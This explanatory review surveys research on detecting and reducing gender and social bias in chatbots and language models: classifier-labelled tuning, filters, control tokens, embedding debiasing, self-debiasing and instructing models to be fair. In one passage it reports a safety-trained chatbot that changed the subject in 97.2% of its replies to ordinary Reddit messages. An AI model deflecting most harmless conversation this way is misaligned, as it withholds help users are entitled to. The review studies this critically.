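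Name scrambling loses nearly all its advantage with adjectives and nouns, as expected of a method that only shuffles names. Sequence-level unlikelihood does best because it penalises the overused words directly. The paper ranks controlled generation second, which holds only for the word-frequency version. Control by classifier labels left more bias than plain tuning.

The remedies rank differently again on the stereotyped sentences, where sequence-level unlikelihood is the worst and token-level the best on one test. These differences are small for such short tests, since the margin of error on a single result is about four points for StereoSet and six for CrowS-Pairs. Much of the improvement over the original model again comes from plain tuning.

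### Names that suggest race as well as gender

The researchers also used 732 names, each associated with a gender and a racial or ethnic group. Classifier bias was 1.64 points for white names, 1.02 for Black names, 0.81 for Hispanic names and 0.37 for Asian American and Pacific Islander names. The researchers suggest that BlenderBot had learned stronger associations for some names than for others. The classifier may also be better at recognising gender in conversations that mention common American names, because its film-dialogue labels came partly from American baby-name statistics.

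Name scrambling reduced all four figures to 0.22 or less. It also reduced token bias across the eight combinations of gender and race from 0.145 to 0.043, whereas plain tuning raised it to 0.254. Smith and Williams did not train a classifier to recognise a speaker's race, because others could misuse it.

### How large is a bias of 1.4 points?

A classifier bias of 1.40 is easier to judge against results on the small talk in ConvAI2 than by its distance from 100%. Dinan and colleagues found that the classifier beat chance on ConvAI2 by only 4.83 points for the speaker and 3.63 for the listener. BlenderBot's 1.22 and 1.54 points are about a quarter and two fifths of those figures. The comparison is rough, since many of the ConvAI2 personas had more gendered detail than a first name.

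Suppose that a tenth of all lines clearly reflected the name's gender and the rest didn't reflect it at all. A perfect reader would be right on the first group and guess on the others, and so would score 55%. A classifier that recognised the gender in only 64% of the first group would score:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 50% = 51.4%

The same reading of 1.4 points could therefore come from a much larger difference that the classifier mostly missed. A reading near zero after a remedy is also weak evidence on its own that the bias is gone. Smith and Williams argue that even a small bias matters when a chatbot talks to very many people.

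The same weakness affects the control tokens, because a threshold of 55% lets many labels that are little better than guesses into the training data. A "neutral" label may mean only that the classifier failed to detect gender bias.

### What the human raters compared

Crowdworkers compared self-chats from three of the tuned models with self-chats from the original to check that the remedies hadn't made the conversations worse. The tuned models used name scrambling, control by word frequencies and sequence-level unlikelihood. The crowdworkers didn't rate control by classifier labels, so the paper's conclusion that people liked "the controlled-generation model" best applies only to the word-frequency version.

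Workers preferred that version's Speaker A for a long conversation 56% of the time and found its Speaker B more human 55% of the time. After sequence-level unlikelihood, they found Speaker A more human in only 44% of comparisons. The other nine results did not differ significantly from an even split. The original model, which served as the baseline, chose words with a different decoding method, so some of the differences may come from decoding.

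The questions were about quality, so the ratings don't show whether people noticed less bias. The researchers also asked workers how far they agreed with statements for or against equality between groups, in case their views affected their choices. The workers most and least in favour of equality gave fairly similar ratings.

### A style classifier instead of a gender classifier

In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) used a different classifier to find and reduce bias. They built HolisticBias, a set of about 460,000 opening lines such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother". The lines combine nearly 600 descriptions of people with various nouns and 26 sentence patterns. The descriptions cover 13 areas, including gender, disability, religion and body type. More than two dozen people, many from the groups concerned, helped choose the descriptions.

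When a woman said she was hard of hearing, BlenderBot 2.0, a later version of the chatbot, replied that it was sorry. It told a non-binary person that this was cool but that it wasn't sure what the term meant. Neither reply is hostile, and a gender classifier would detect little in either. Smith and colleagues therefore used a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply has each of 217 styles, such as "Sympathetic" or "Confused". They first replaced each description of a group in the replies with "left-handed", so that the group mentioned would not affect the style scores.

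Their measure, Full Gen Bias, is the amount by which the styles vary between descriptions:

Full Gen Bias = average over sentence patterns of (sum over styles of the variance between descriptions)

If replies to deaf people averaged 10% on "Sympathetic" and replies to tall people 2%, the variance for that style would be 0.0016. The paper multiplies its results by 1,000, so this would contribute 1.6 to the full score. That score was 8.89 for the larger BlenderBot 2.0 and 3.04 for DialoGPT.

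To reduce the bias, the researchers labelled each reply according to how typical its style was of replies to the same description:

b = sum over styles of (reply − overall average) × (average for the description − overall average)

They illustrate this with two styles and the word "poly", short for polyamorous. Replies in general average 2.4% sympathetic and 0.9% confused, and replies to "poly" average 1.8% and 2.4%. One reply that doesn't know what the word means scores 0.4% and 5.3%:

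b = (−2.0 × −0.6) + (4.4 × 1.5) = 7.8

A friendlier reply, at 4.2% and 0.1%, scores −2.3. Replies that scored above a threshold were labelled "bias" and the rest "no_bias". The researchers trained the chatbot on the labelled replies, then set the label to "no_bias".

| Model | Original | Tuned without labels | Tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 3B | 8.89 | 10.82 | 6.74 |
| DialoGPT | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.66 |

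Tuning with labels reduced Full Gen Bias by 24% for BlenderBot 2.0 and 13% for DialoGPT. Tuning without labels made BlenderBot 2.0 more biased, so the labels themselves had a larger effect than the 24% reduction. For descriptions of gender and sex, bias fell by 26% for BlenderBot 2.0 and 3% for DialoGPT.

The style classifier both supplied the labels and measured the result, as the gender classifier had in 2021, but this time a separate count of phrases supports the result. Among the 20 descriptions of disability with the most biased replies, the share of replies containing "i'm sorry to hear" fell from 30.3% to 19.4%.

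The tuning also had side effects. Differences in sympathy, curiosity and confusion fell by more than half, but differences in hateful and envious styles grew. The share of replies that simply repeated the user's line rose from 17.3% to 20.0%. When the user said they hated people who are deaf, the tuned model repeated the line every time, while the original model had done so a quarter of the time. Repetition may have improved the score, because a copied line adds no sympathy or confusion. Human raters found the original and tuned models about equally good, but the researchers had filtered out potentially inflammatory lines before the raters saw them.

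These labels worked better than the gender classifier's, perhaps partly because they describe a reply in relation to the person it answers. Sympathy counts as biased only where the model gives it unusually often, whereas the 2021 classifier gave a feminine line the same label whether it followed Danielle or Josh. But the word-frequency labels of 2021 also took the name into account, and they made the vocabulary more uneven even as classifier bias fell. Smith and colleagues didn't report token bias for HolisticBias, so it is unknown whether the same happened there.

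## Why detecting bias does not by itself reduce it

Training on labelled conversations reduced some kinds of bias in these experiments, but left others unchanged or sometimes made them worse. Accurate labels don't always lead to less biased replies, for several reasons, most of which simple arithmetic explains.

### A detector leaves the generator unchanged

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 100 of which are biased, and a detector flags 80% of the biased replies and 5% of the others. That makes 125 flags, of which 80 are correct. If nobody acts on the flags, users still receive all 100 biased replies.

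The simplest way to act on the flags is to block the flagged replies.

| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the chatbot | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Sent to users | 20 | 855 | 875 |

The biased share falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the filter also blocks 45 good replies. When bias is rarer, the filter blocks more good replies for each biased one it catches. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were biased, the same filter would block 8 of them and about 50 good ones.

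Detecting a chatbot's biased replies doesn't change the chatbot. If about 100 of its last 1,000 replies were biased, about 100 of its next 1,000 will be too. A filter can block the replies it detects, but Xu and colleagues point out in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that people who download an open model can remove the filter.

A filter also needs something to send in place of a blocked reply. It can send a stock phrase, change the subject or ask the chatbot to try again, but trying again works only if the chatbot can write something better. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 write ten continuations of each prompt and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic. This worked poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely gave them a non-toxic continuation.

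Filtering is best suited to bias that someone could recognise in a single reply, such as BlenderBot's agreement that women belong in the home.

### Bias across many replies

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harm from distributional harm. A single output, such as a slur, can cause instance harm. Distributional harm appears only across many outputs, such as when a model writes most doctors as men. Of the 17 language model tests the paper classifies, 13 measure distributional harm.

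Rauh and colleagues distinguish harm to the subject of a text, its reader and its apparent author, which is close to the division into ABOUT, TO and AS. All but three of the tests cover harm to the subject. The researchers note that a test based on pronouns can't measure harm to readers.

A filter that checks one reply at a time can leave a distributional difference largely intact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of a chatbot's replies to women and 10% of its replies to men mention childcare. Each of these replies may be helpful. A filter removes half of them from each group.

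| | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 | 3.0 |
| After | 15 of 85 (17.6%) | 5 of 95 (5.3%) | 12.4 | 3.4 |

The gap has narrowed and the ratio has risen, but the odds ratio is unchanged. Before filtering, the odds of a childcare reply are 30 to 70 for women and 10 to 90 for men, so women's odds are 3.9 times as high. The filter halves both odds, so women's are still 3.9 times as high. Any filter that removes the same share of childcare replies from both groups leaves the odds ratio unchanged, unless it removes all of them.

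Removing all the childcare replies would make the groups equal, but then the chatbot couldn't discuss childcare with anyone. To reduce childcare replies to 10% of the replies women receive, the filter would have to remove about 22 of the 30 childcare replies to women and none of those to men. That would require the user's gender and a decision that 10% was the right share, and a childcare detector provides neither.

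*When the Top Answer Decides* examines decision models, which choose from a list of answers, and a safeguard that their makers recommend, which is to act only on answers given with high confidence. The test questions didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so naming either one was a guess. For IBM's granite-switch, the safeguard reduced these guesses from 347 to 212 but raised the stereotyped share from 76% to 85%, because stereotyped guesses fell by a smaller proportion (from about 264 to 180) than the others (from about 83 to 32). Perplexity's model went from 43 guesses, 81% of them stereotyped, to 16, all of them stereotyped. For a model from Liquid AI, the stereotyped share fell slightly, from 72% to 67%. The safeguard selects answers by confidence, and most of these models were more confident when they followed a stereotype.

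### Setting a target for the whole output

A detector can help with distributional bias if the training has a target for the output as a whole. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model that should always write about sport and mention female characters in half of its texts. Methods that reward each text separately can enforce the first requirement but not the second. If each text that mentions a woman earns a reward, the model scores highest by mentioning women in every text.

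They instead adjust the probability of each possible text x:

new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × e^(λ × φ(x))

Here φ(x) is 1 if a detector finds a female character in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets how much more likely such texts become. This adjustment reaches the target while staying as close as possible to the original model, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. If the original model mentioned women in 10% of its texts, e^λ would have to be 9 to make the two kinds of text equally likely, since 10 × 9 = 90. A model is then trained to imitate the adjusted probabilities, so the detector's labels do change the generator.

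The detector's mistakes affect the result too. Suppose it has the same error rates as the detector in the filter example, and 10% of the original texts mention women. Only 64% of the texts it flags would really mention a woman, as would 2.3% of those it doesn't flag. When the detector's count reached 50%, the true share would be:

0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 2.3% ≈ 33%

### How label errors weaken a control token

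Control tokens also change the generator, but wrong labels make the tokens less distinct. Suppose half of the training replies are truly feminine and half truly masculine on some dimension, and a classifier labels each kind correctly with probability a, with errors that don't depend on the wording. Let F be the probability of a particular reply among the truly feminine replies, and M its probability among the truly masculine ones.

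A share a of the replies with the feminine token are then truly feminine, and the remaining 1 − a are masculine. For the masculine token, the shares are reversed.

P(reply | feminine token) = a × F + (1 − a) × M

P(reply | masculine token) = (1 − a) × F + a × M

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the contrast that the model can learn:

contrast = (2a − 1) × (F − M)

The factor 2a − 1 is 1 when the labels are perfect, so the model can learn the full difference, and 0 when they are random, so the tokens carry no information. The same factor applies to the frequency of a word. In the table's invented example, "lovely" occurs in 8% of truly feminine replies and 2% of truly masculine ones.

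| Label accuracy | Factor | "Lovely" with feminine token | "Lovely" with masculine token | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 6.0 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.4 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 0.6 |

These accuracies are close to what the 2020 classifier achieved for listeners in the rewritten conversations (78.25%) and for speakers in ordinary small talk (54.83%). A classifier with 55% accuracy preserves only a tenth of the contrast that a perfect one would. More data with the same labels would let the model learn that tenth more precisely but would not make it larger. Measuring the contrast as reliably at 55% accuracy as at 78% would take roughly 30 times as many examples.

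Uneven classes lower the factor further. If only 10% of the replies were truly feminine, a classifier with 78% accuracy on each kind would put the feminine label on more masculine replies than feminine ones, and the factor would fall from 0.56 to 0.25.

Real classifier errors depend on the wording, so they can make the contrast too strong instead of too weak. If a classifier labels every reply with "lovely" as feminine, the word never follows a masculine token in the training data, although men do use it. The model then learns the classifier's stereotype of how women talk. This may partly explain why the sample replies for AS included "Awwww" for women and "bro" for men.

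A developer can make the labels more accurate by keeping only those with high confidence scores. This has a similar drawback, because the examples kept will tend to be those in which people's writing most closely matches the patterns the classifier has learned for their gender.

### Bias that survives a perfect score

When developers train a model to do well on a measure of bias, the score can improve while much of the bias remains. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this in word embeddings.

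A common measure of a word's gender bias is its position along the line from "she" to "he". One method sets that position to zero for every word that isn't gendered by meaning. Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers and the first is its position on this line:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−3, 6) | (0, 6) |
| receptionist | (−3, 5) | (0, 5) |
| captain | (3, −5) | (0, −5) |

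All three words now score zero for gender bias. But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so a program could still sort the words into the same two groups.

Gonen and Goldberg tested this method and another that trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number, which users can leave out. They had a program sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half masculine and half feminine, into two clusters without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The figures show how often the results matched the words' original bias.

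| Embeddings | Clusters (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First method, before | 99.9 | 98.25 |
| First method, after | 92.5 | 88.88 |
| Second method, standard embeddings | 100 | 98.65 |
| Second method, new embeddings | 85.6 | 96.53 |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction indicates a word's bias but doesn't determine it. They tested the most biased words, so the results would probably be weaker across the whole vocabulary. Recovering a word's old association also doesn't prove that the association harms anyone. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned that a program for screening job applications, for example, could still learn to favour men from the words that remain grouped together.

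### Scores that do not predict behaviour

A bias score for embeddings may not predict bias in the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) by both increasing and reducing the bias in embeddings. They measured that bias with WEAT, which compares how close male and female words are to sets of words about topics such as careers and family. Then they put the embeddings into programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech, and measured how much the programs' accuracy differed between groups.

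Across hundreds of trained models, bias in the embeddings was not consistently related to bias in the program that used them. For English pronouns, more bias in the embeddings went with more bias in the program with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText. For English hate speech, embedding bias correlated positively with missed cases when the finished embeddings had been altered, and negatively when the training text had been altered. The Spanish results showed no consistent pattern.

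Later work suggests that mismatched tests are part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison using words taken from the application tests. The correlation becomes moderate to high for pronouns but stays close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero leave a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes an internal measure that correlates strongly with application bias when both use the same dataset, but explains only 2.5% of the variation when the internal measure uses a different one.

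These studies used classifiers or older embeddings, which differ considerably from chatbots. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models trained to follow instructions. The short tests included asking whom "he" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The more realistic tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a description of a typical user, and an exercise for someone learning English. Choosing the model that was least biased on the short tests was no better than choosing at random for getting the least biased stories, descriptions or exercises. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a good result on bedtime stories wouldn't guarantee one on language exercises. With only seven models, however, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

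A study of social class also found a gap between association and action in newer models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight models to estimate how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored identical applications under different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 points higher, on a scale of 100, for elite surnames than for common ones, but its decisions hardly differed. Across the models, the correlation between association and biased decisions was 0.20 and not statistically significant. An estimate based on eight models is very imprecise, but Gemini's result shows that a model can make a strong association without acting on it.

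Better measures of bias may predict a model's behaviour more closely. *RPAM* (2026) proposes a measure of association that predicts a model's outputs well, and validates it on older models including GPT-2 and T5-small. A developer still has to check that the measure predicts outputs for their own model and task, particularly after training the model to score better on it.

### A low score can come from a lack of clues

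Most lines in ordinary conversation have nothing to do with gender, which limits how well even an excellent detector can perform. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input. They scored the probes with AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

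On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probes scored almost 1.0. On more realistic text they scored between 0.55 and 0.75. Hai and Li derive the highest possible score from the share of texts that contain a clue, α. If the clues are unmistakable, their formula reduces to:

highest AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

If a fraction α of texts have a clue, the probe ranks a pair correctly when at least one of the two texts has one. Neither text has a clue with probability (1 − α)², and the probe then ranks the pair at random and is wrong half the time. The share of pairs it ranks correctly is therefore at most about 0.76 if 30% of texts have a clue, and about 0.60 if 10% do.

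Hai and Li recommend calling a score near 0.5 "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" if the sample is too small to reveal a difference. They calculate that if clues are half as common, about four times as many texts are needed to detect a difference.

### Scoring a filter with its own classifier

In *Recipes for Safety*, Xu and colleagues warn that a filter will "appear to be perfect" if the same classifier also scores the results. In the invented example of 1,000 replies, the filter blocks every reply the classifier flags, so the classifier finds nothing to flag among the remaining 875. The measured rate of bias is zero, although 20 of those 875 replies are biased.

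A second classifier doesn't necessarily reveal the true rate of biased replies, which is 2.3%. If it misses the same replies as the first, the measured rate is again zero. If it has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 16 of the 20 biased replies and about 43 good ones, for a measured rate of 6.7%.

Some real classifiers agree with each other far more than others do. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared classifiers that developers have used to remove harmful text from training data. One called profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier built with FastText, but 90% of those flagged by Google's Perspective. How well a filter appears to work could therefore depend heavily on which classifier scores it.

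Xu and colleagues therefore recommend relying on human judgements when a classifier is part of the system. Their results include several automatic scores that look too good. When they prevented BlenderBot from using words on two lists of offensive terms, the share of its replies containing words from the standard offensive-word list fell to zero. But the model still produced offensive replies using permitted words, and a classifier flagged 9.1% of its replies to Reddit messages with one list blocked and 7.9% with the other, compared with 10.0% before.

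They also trained a version of the chatbot from scratch on data in which a change of subject replaced the reply wherever a classifier had found something unsafe. The scoring classifier flagged 0.1% of this model's replies to Reddit messages, but the model had changed the subject in 97.2% of them. In conversations designed to provoke the model, people judged 68.3% of its replies acceptable. These conversations were harder than the Reddit messages, so the 0.1% and 68.3% aren't directly comparable, but the first figure would not have been enough to predict the second.

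The same caution applies to gender bias. When Smith and Williams used the same classifier for both the labels and the score, that score improved slightly, but the independent measure of vocabulary got much worse.

### Filters that remove people

A classifier that mistakes harmless mentions of a group for abuse will remove the group along with the abuse. The detoxification study by Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

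- training it further on non-toxic comments
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal numbers as it writes
- combining its word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- choosing the least toxic of ten continuations

All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the model worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities. This was measured with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The second method raised perplexity to 2.1 times its original level on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

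Stronger detoxification made the difference larger. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the third method, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting was extreme, but even at ordinary settings, people found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

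The researchers trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English sometimes mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. They give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Word lists and classifiers used to clean training data can have a similar effect on women. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned about 128,000 identifiable people. The table shows the percentage of mentions that some of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from former colonies and for certain minorities in Western countries.

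| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The word list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so few overall that, by these figures, women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Part of the difference in rates comes from the subject matter of the removed text. The occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among their most common occupations in the data. Removing such text may be reasonable, but it affects women more than men.

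Quality filters had the opposite effect. One that kept pages resembling those linked from Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. However, it kept 69.3% of the sentences other filters had flagged as harmful, so it was not a better way to remove harmful text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that few included any check for such effects. A developer can look for them by measuring the rate of false alarms separately for harmless text about each group. The average rate could be 5%, for example, even if the rate is 3% for text about men and 10% for text about women.

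### When detectors do help

Better detection can directly improve replies when the detector controls what users receive. Xu and colleagues gave BlenderBot three different safety filters and had people judge its replies to the same 180 provocative conversations. They also recorded how often each filter interrupted ordinary conversations by changing the subject.

| Classifier in the filter | F1 for unsafe messages | Acceptable replies (%) | Interruptions in ordinary chats (%) |
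|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | – |
| From 2019 | 48.3 | 78.2 | 4.9 |
| New, with standard data | 61.0 | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| New, with provocative conversations | 80.8 | 94.4 | 0.3 |

As the classifiers improved, users would have received more acceptable replies and fewer needless interruptions. People also found the filtered chatbots about as engaging as the original. The best classifier had learned from provocative conversations much like those in the test, so it might work less well on new kinds of provocation. The study measured offensive language, most of which a person can recognise from a reply and its context. A better detector of stereotypes in single replies should help in the same way, but nothing in these results suggests that it would correct an imbalance across thousands of individually harmless replies.

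Developers can also use detectors to select training data. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller chatbot after removing every example in which the classifier had flagged the reply or its context. The rate of flagged replies to Reddit messages fell from 15.9% to 5.8%, and 70% of the data remained. Removing everything written by frequently offensive users left only 30% of the data and lowered the rate less, to 11.1%, because many other users are occasionally offensive. After fine-tuning on politer conversations, the two methods gave similar results.

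A chatbot trained on data with the abuse removed may simply repeat a user's offensive words, because it has never encountered abuse. The researchers therefore also tried replacing unsafe replies in the data with a change of subject. One model trained this way responded to "Women belong in the home" by proposing to talk about Piccadilly Circus, which was odd but better than agreeing. When they fine-tuned BlenderBot on such data, people accepted 75.6% of its replies, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier worked as a filter. The chatbot evidently did not learn from examples everything the classifier could detect.

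A detector can also choose the better of two answers for preference training, the method Cheng and colleagues used with human rewrites. If it chooses correctly with probability a and its errors are unrelated to the wording, the average push towards better answers at the start of training is multiplied by 2a − 1, as with control tokens. A detector that is right 78% of the time could still be useful with enough pairs, while one that is right 55% of the time would give very little guidance. If the detector consistently overlooks polite stereotypes, training may make them more common, since they are rewarded as much as fair answers.

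Reducing bias in training data may not reduce it in the model. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system that finds and corrects stereotypes and uneven representation in a dataset. By its own measures, the corrected data was less biased. But when three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained on that data, the effects on their bias were inconsistent after accounting for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Developers who clean their data with a detector therefore still need to test the finished model's replies, preferably with a measure not used in the cleaning.

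## Whether current assistants can correct the bias they recognise

A separate bias detector does not change the chatbot it checks, but a current assistant can write a stereotyped reply and also recognise it as stereotyped when asked. If assistants applied that ability when writing, they would need little further correction. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether they do, first by having models assess text and later by instructing them to be fair.

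### Self-diagnosis

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave a language model a text followed by a question, such as whether the text contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

P(threat | text) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the estimate is 75%. The other 92% belongs to words that don't answer the question, so the formula excludes it.

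The test used 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2 for each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and attacks on someone's identity. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 72.7% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 model was right 87.3% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with Google's Perspective classifier, which has errors of its own. The test sentences were those Perspective had scored highest and lowest, so few were borderline. The six attributes did not include gender stereotyping, because Perspective doesn't measure it.

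A model can diagnose a text only after generating it, so Schick and colleagues did not regard self-diagnosis as a remedy. They looked for a way to use the same ability while the model generates the text.

### Self-debiasing

Their method, self-debiasing, makes the model predict each word twice. The first prediction uses the ordinary text. For the second, a program adds an introduction announcing that the text discriminates against people because of, for example, their gender. Words that become more probable after this introduction are probably part of the bias, so the program makes them less likely:

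Δ = P(word | text) − P(word | introduction and text)

new P(word) ∝ P(word | text) × e^(λ × Δ) if Δ is negative

Words with a positive Δ keep their original probability until the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The number λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the text is "The woman worked as a". The model gives "nurse" a probability of 20% without the introduction and 30% with it, so Δ is −0.10. With λ at 10, the program multiplies the 20% by e^(−1), or 0.37, which gives 7.4%. "Surgeon" falls from 5% to 2% with the introduction, so the program leaves it at 5%. If "nurse" is the only word it reduces, the rescaled probabilities are 8.4% for "nurse" and 5.7% for "surgeon".

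The researchers tested the method on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Averaged over the six attributes, the share of GPT-2's continuations that Perspective flagged fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with λ at 10, and to 17.6% with λ at 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the stronger setting. Human judges found about half as many problems at that setting and rated the text as slightly more fluent.

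The evidence on gender comes from CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotyped sentence pairs on which 50% is ideal. Self-debiasing lowered the score of the smaller BERT from 58.0% to 51.9%, the larger BERT from 55.3% to 54.2% and a related model, RoBERTa, from 58.4% to 54.2%. All three models got worse on sexual orientation. The researchers suggest this is because both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, as in "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same claim about straight men, so the introduction makes both more probable.

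Recognition affects the output here only because a separate program applies it to every word. The model's weights stay the same, so the bias returns when the operator switches the program off.

### Asking a model to be fair

By 2023, models followed instructions well enough for researchers to try a simpler approach, which was to ask them to avoid bias. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic models trained with human feedback that had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters.

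One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, someone sees a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "can't be determined". The researchers asked such questions in three ways:

- with no further instruction
- with a request for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes
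- with the same request, after the model had written out how to avoid stereotyping

Without an instruction to avoid bias, bias stayed near zero in small models and rose in models above 22 billion parameters. In the largest model, the instruction cut the bias score by about 43%, or by about 84% when combined with written reasoning. These figures cover nine kinds of bias. Gender bias was fairly low to begin with, so there was less to remove.

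A second test had models fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Without an instruction, the probability of a feminine pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in the occupation. With the request and written reasoning, the largest model's correlation fell to about zero, mostly because it wrote "their". When the prompt instead stated what percentage of pronouns should be feminine, based on labour statistics, the correlation rose to nearly 1. The model could follow either standard, but a person had to choose which one.

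Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. In a test about admitting law students to a class, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

### Right answers with a wrong diagnosis

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models begin to self-correct at about 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes this threshold. Other researchers have asked whether models that give the corrected answer also recognise the stereotype.

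In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on BBQ. They first asked each model for an unbiased answer. Separately, they showed it the same situation with a biased answer and asked whether that answer stereotyped a particular group. The models gave the correct diagnosis for only 66.6% of the gender questions they had answered correctly. Guessing would probably score about 50%, since the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question.

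Every question in this test lacks the information needed to answer it, so "Not answerable" is always correct. A model that associates requests for fairness with that choice will therefore score well even if it does not diagnose bias. Ganguli and colleagues partly ruled out this shortcut for their own models, which remained accurate on questions that did contain the answer.

Liu, Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on short texts about these situations. Self-correction usually improved when the texts left out the sentence identifying the stereotype, but became much worse when they left out the sentence about what to do. Models trained on a more detailed explanation of the stereotype usually performed worse than the original model. Teaching small models to recognise a stereotype can therefore fail to improve their answers or make them worse.

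Two related papers also describe self-correction as shallow. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models use outside feedback poorly when they correct themselves. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a request for fairness changes the model's answer but has little effect on its internal representation of the harmful content. A shallow correction can still help the user who receives it, but the model may not correct itself when a request doesn't resemble a test of fairness.

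### A fairness instruction in hiring

Hiring decisions are a harder test than BBQ because no answer is obviously unbiased. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real CVs from 24 industries. They changed only the candidate's name, or added "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them" to a gender-neutral name. In separate conversations, each model rated the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary.

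Averaged over the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same CV to get the job, and most models rated them as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay. The largest industry gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Averaged across industries, the gap was under three cents. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures don't cover the assistants of late 2026.

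The researchers tried asking the model to explain its answer and telling it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither remedy reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons mainly made the models stricter, cutting the hiring rate by 15% to 40%. GPT-3.5's baseline hiring decisions did not differ significantly between pronoun groups (p = 0.26), but they did after the researchers added the fairness instruction (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷).

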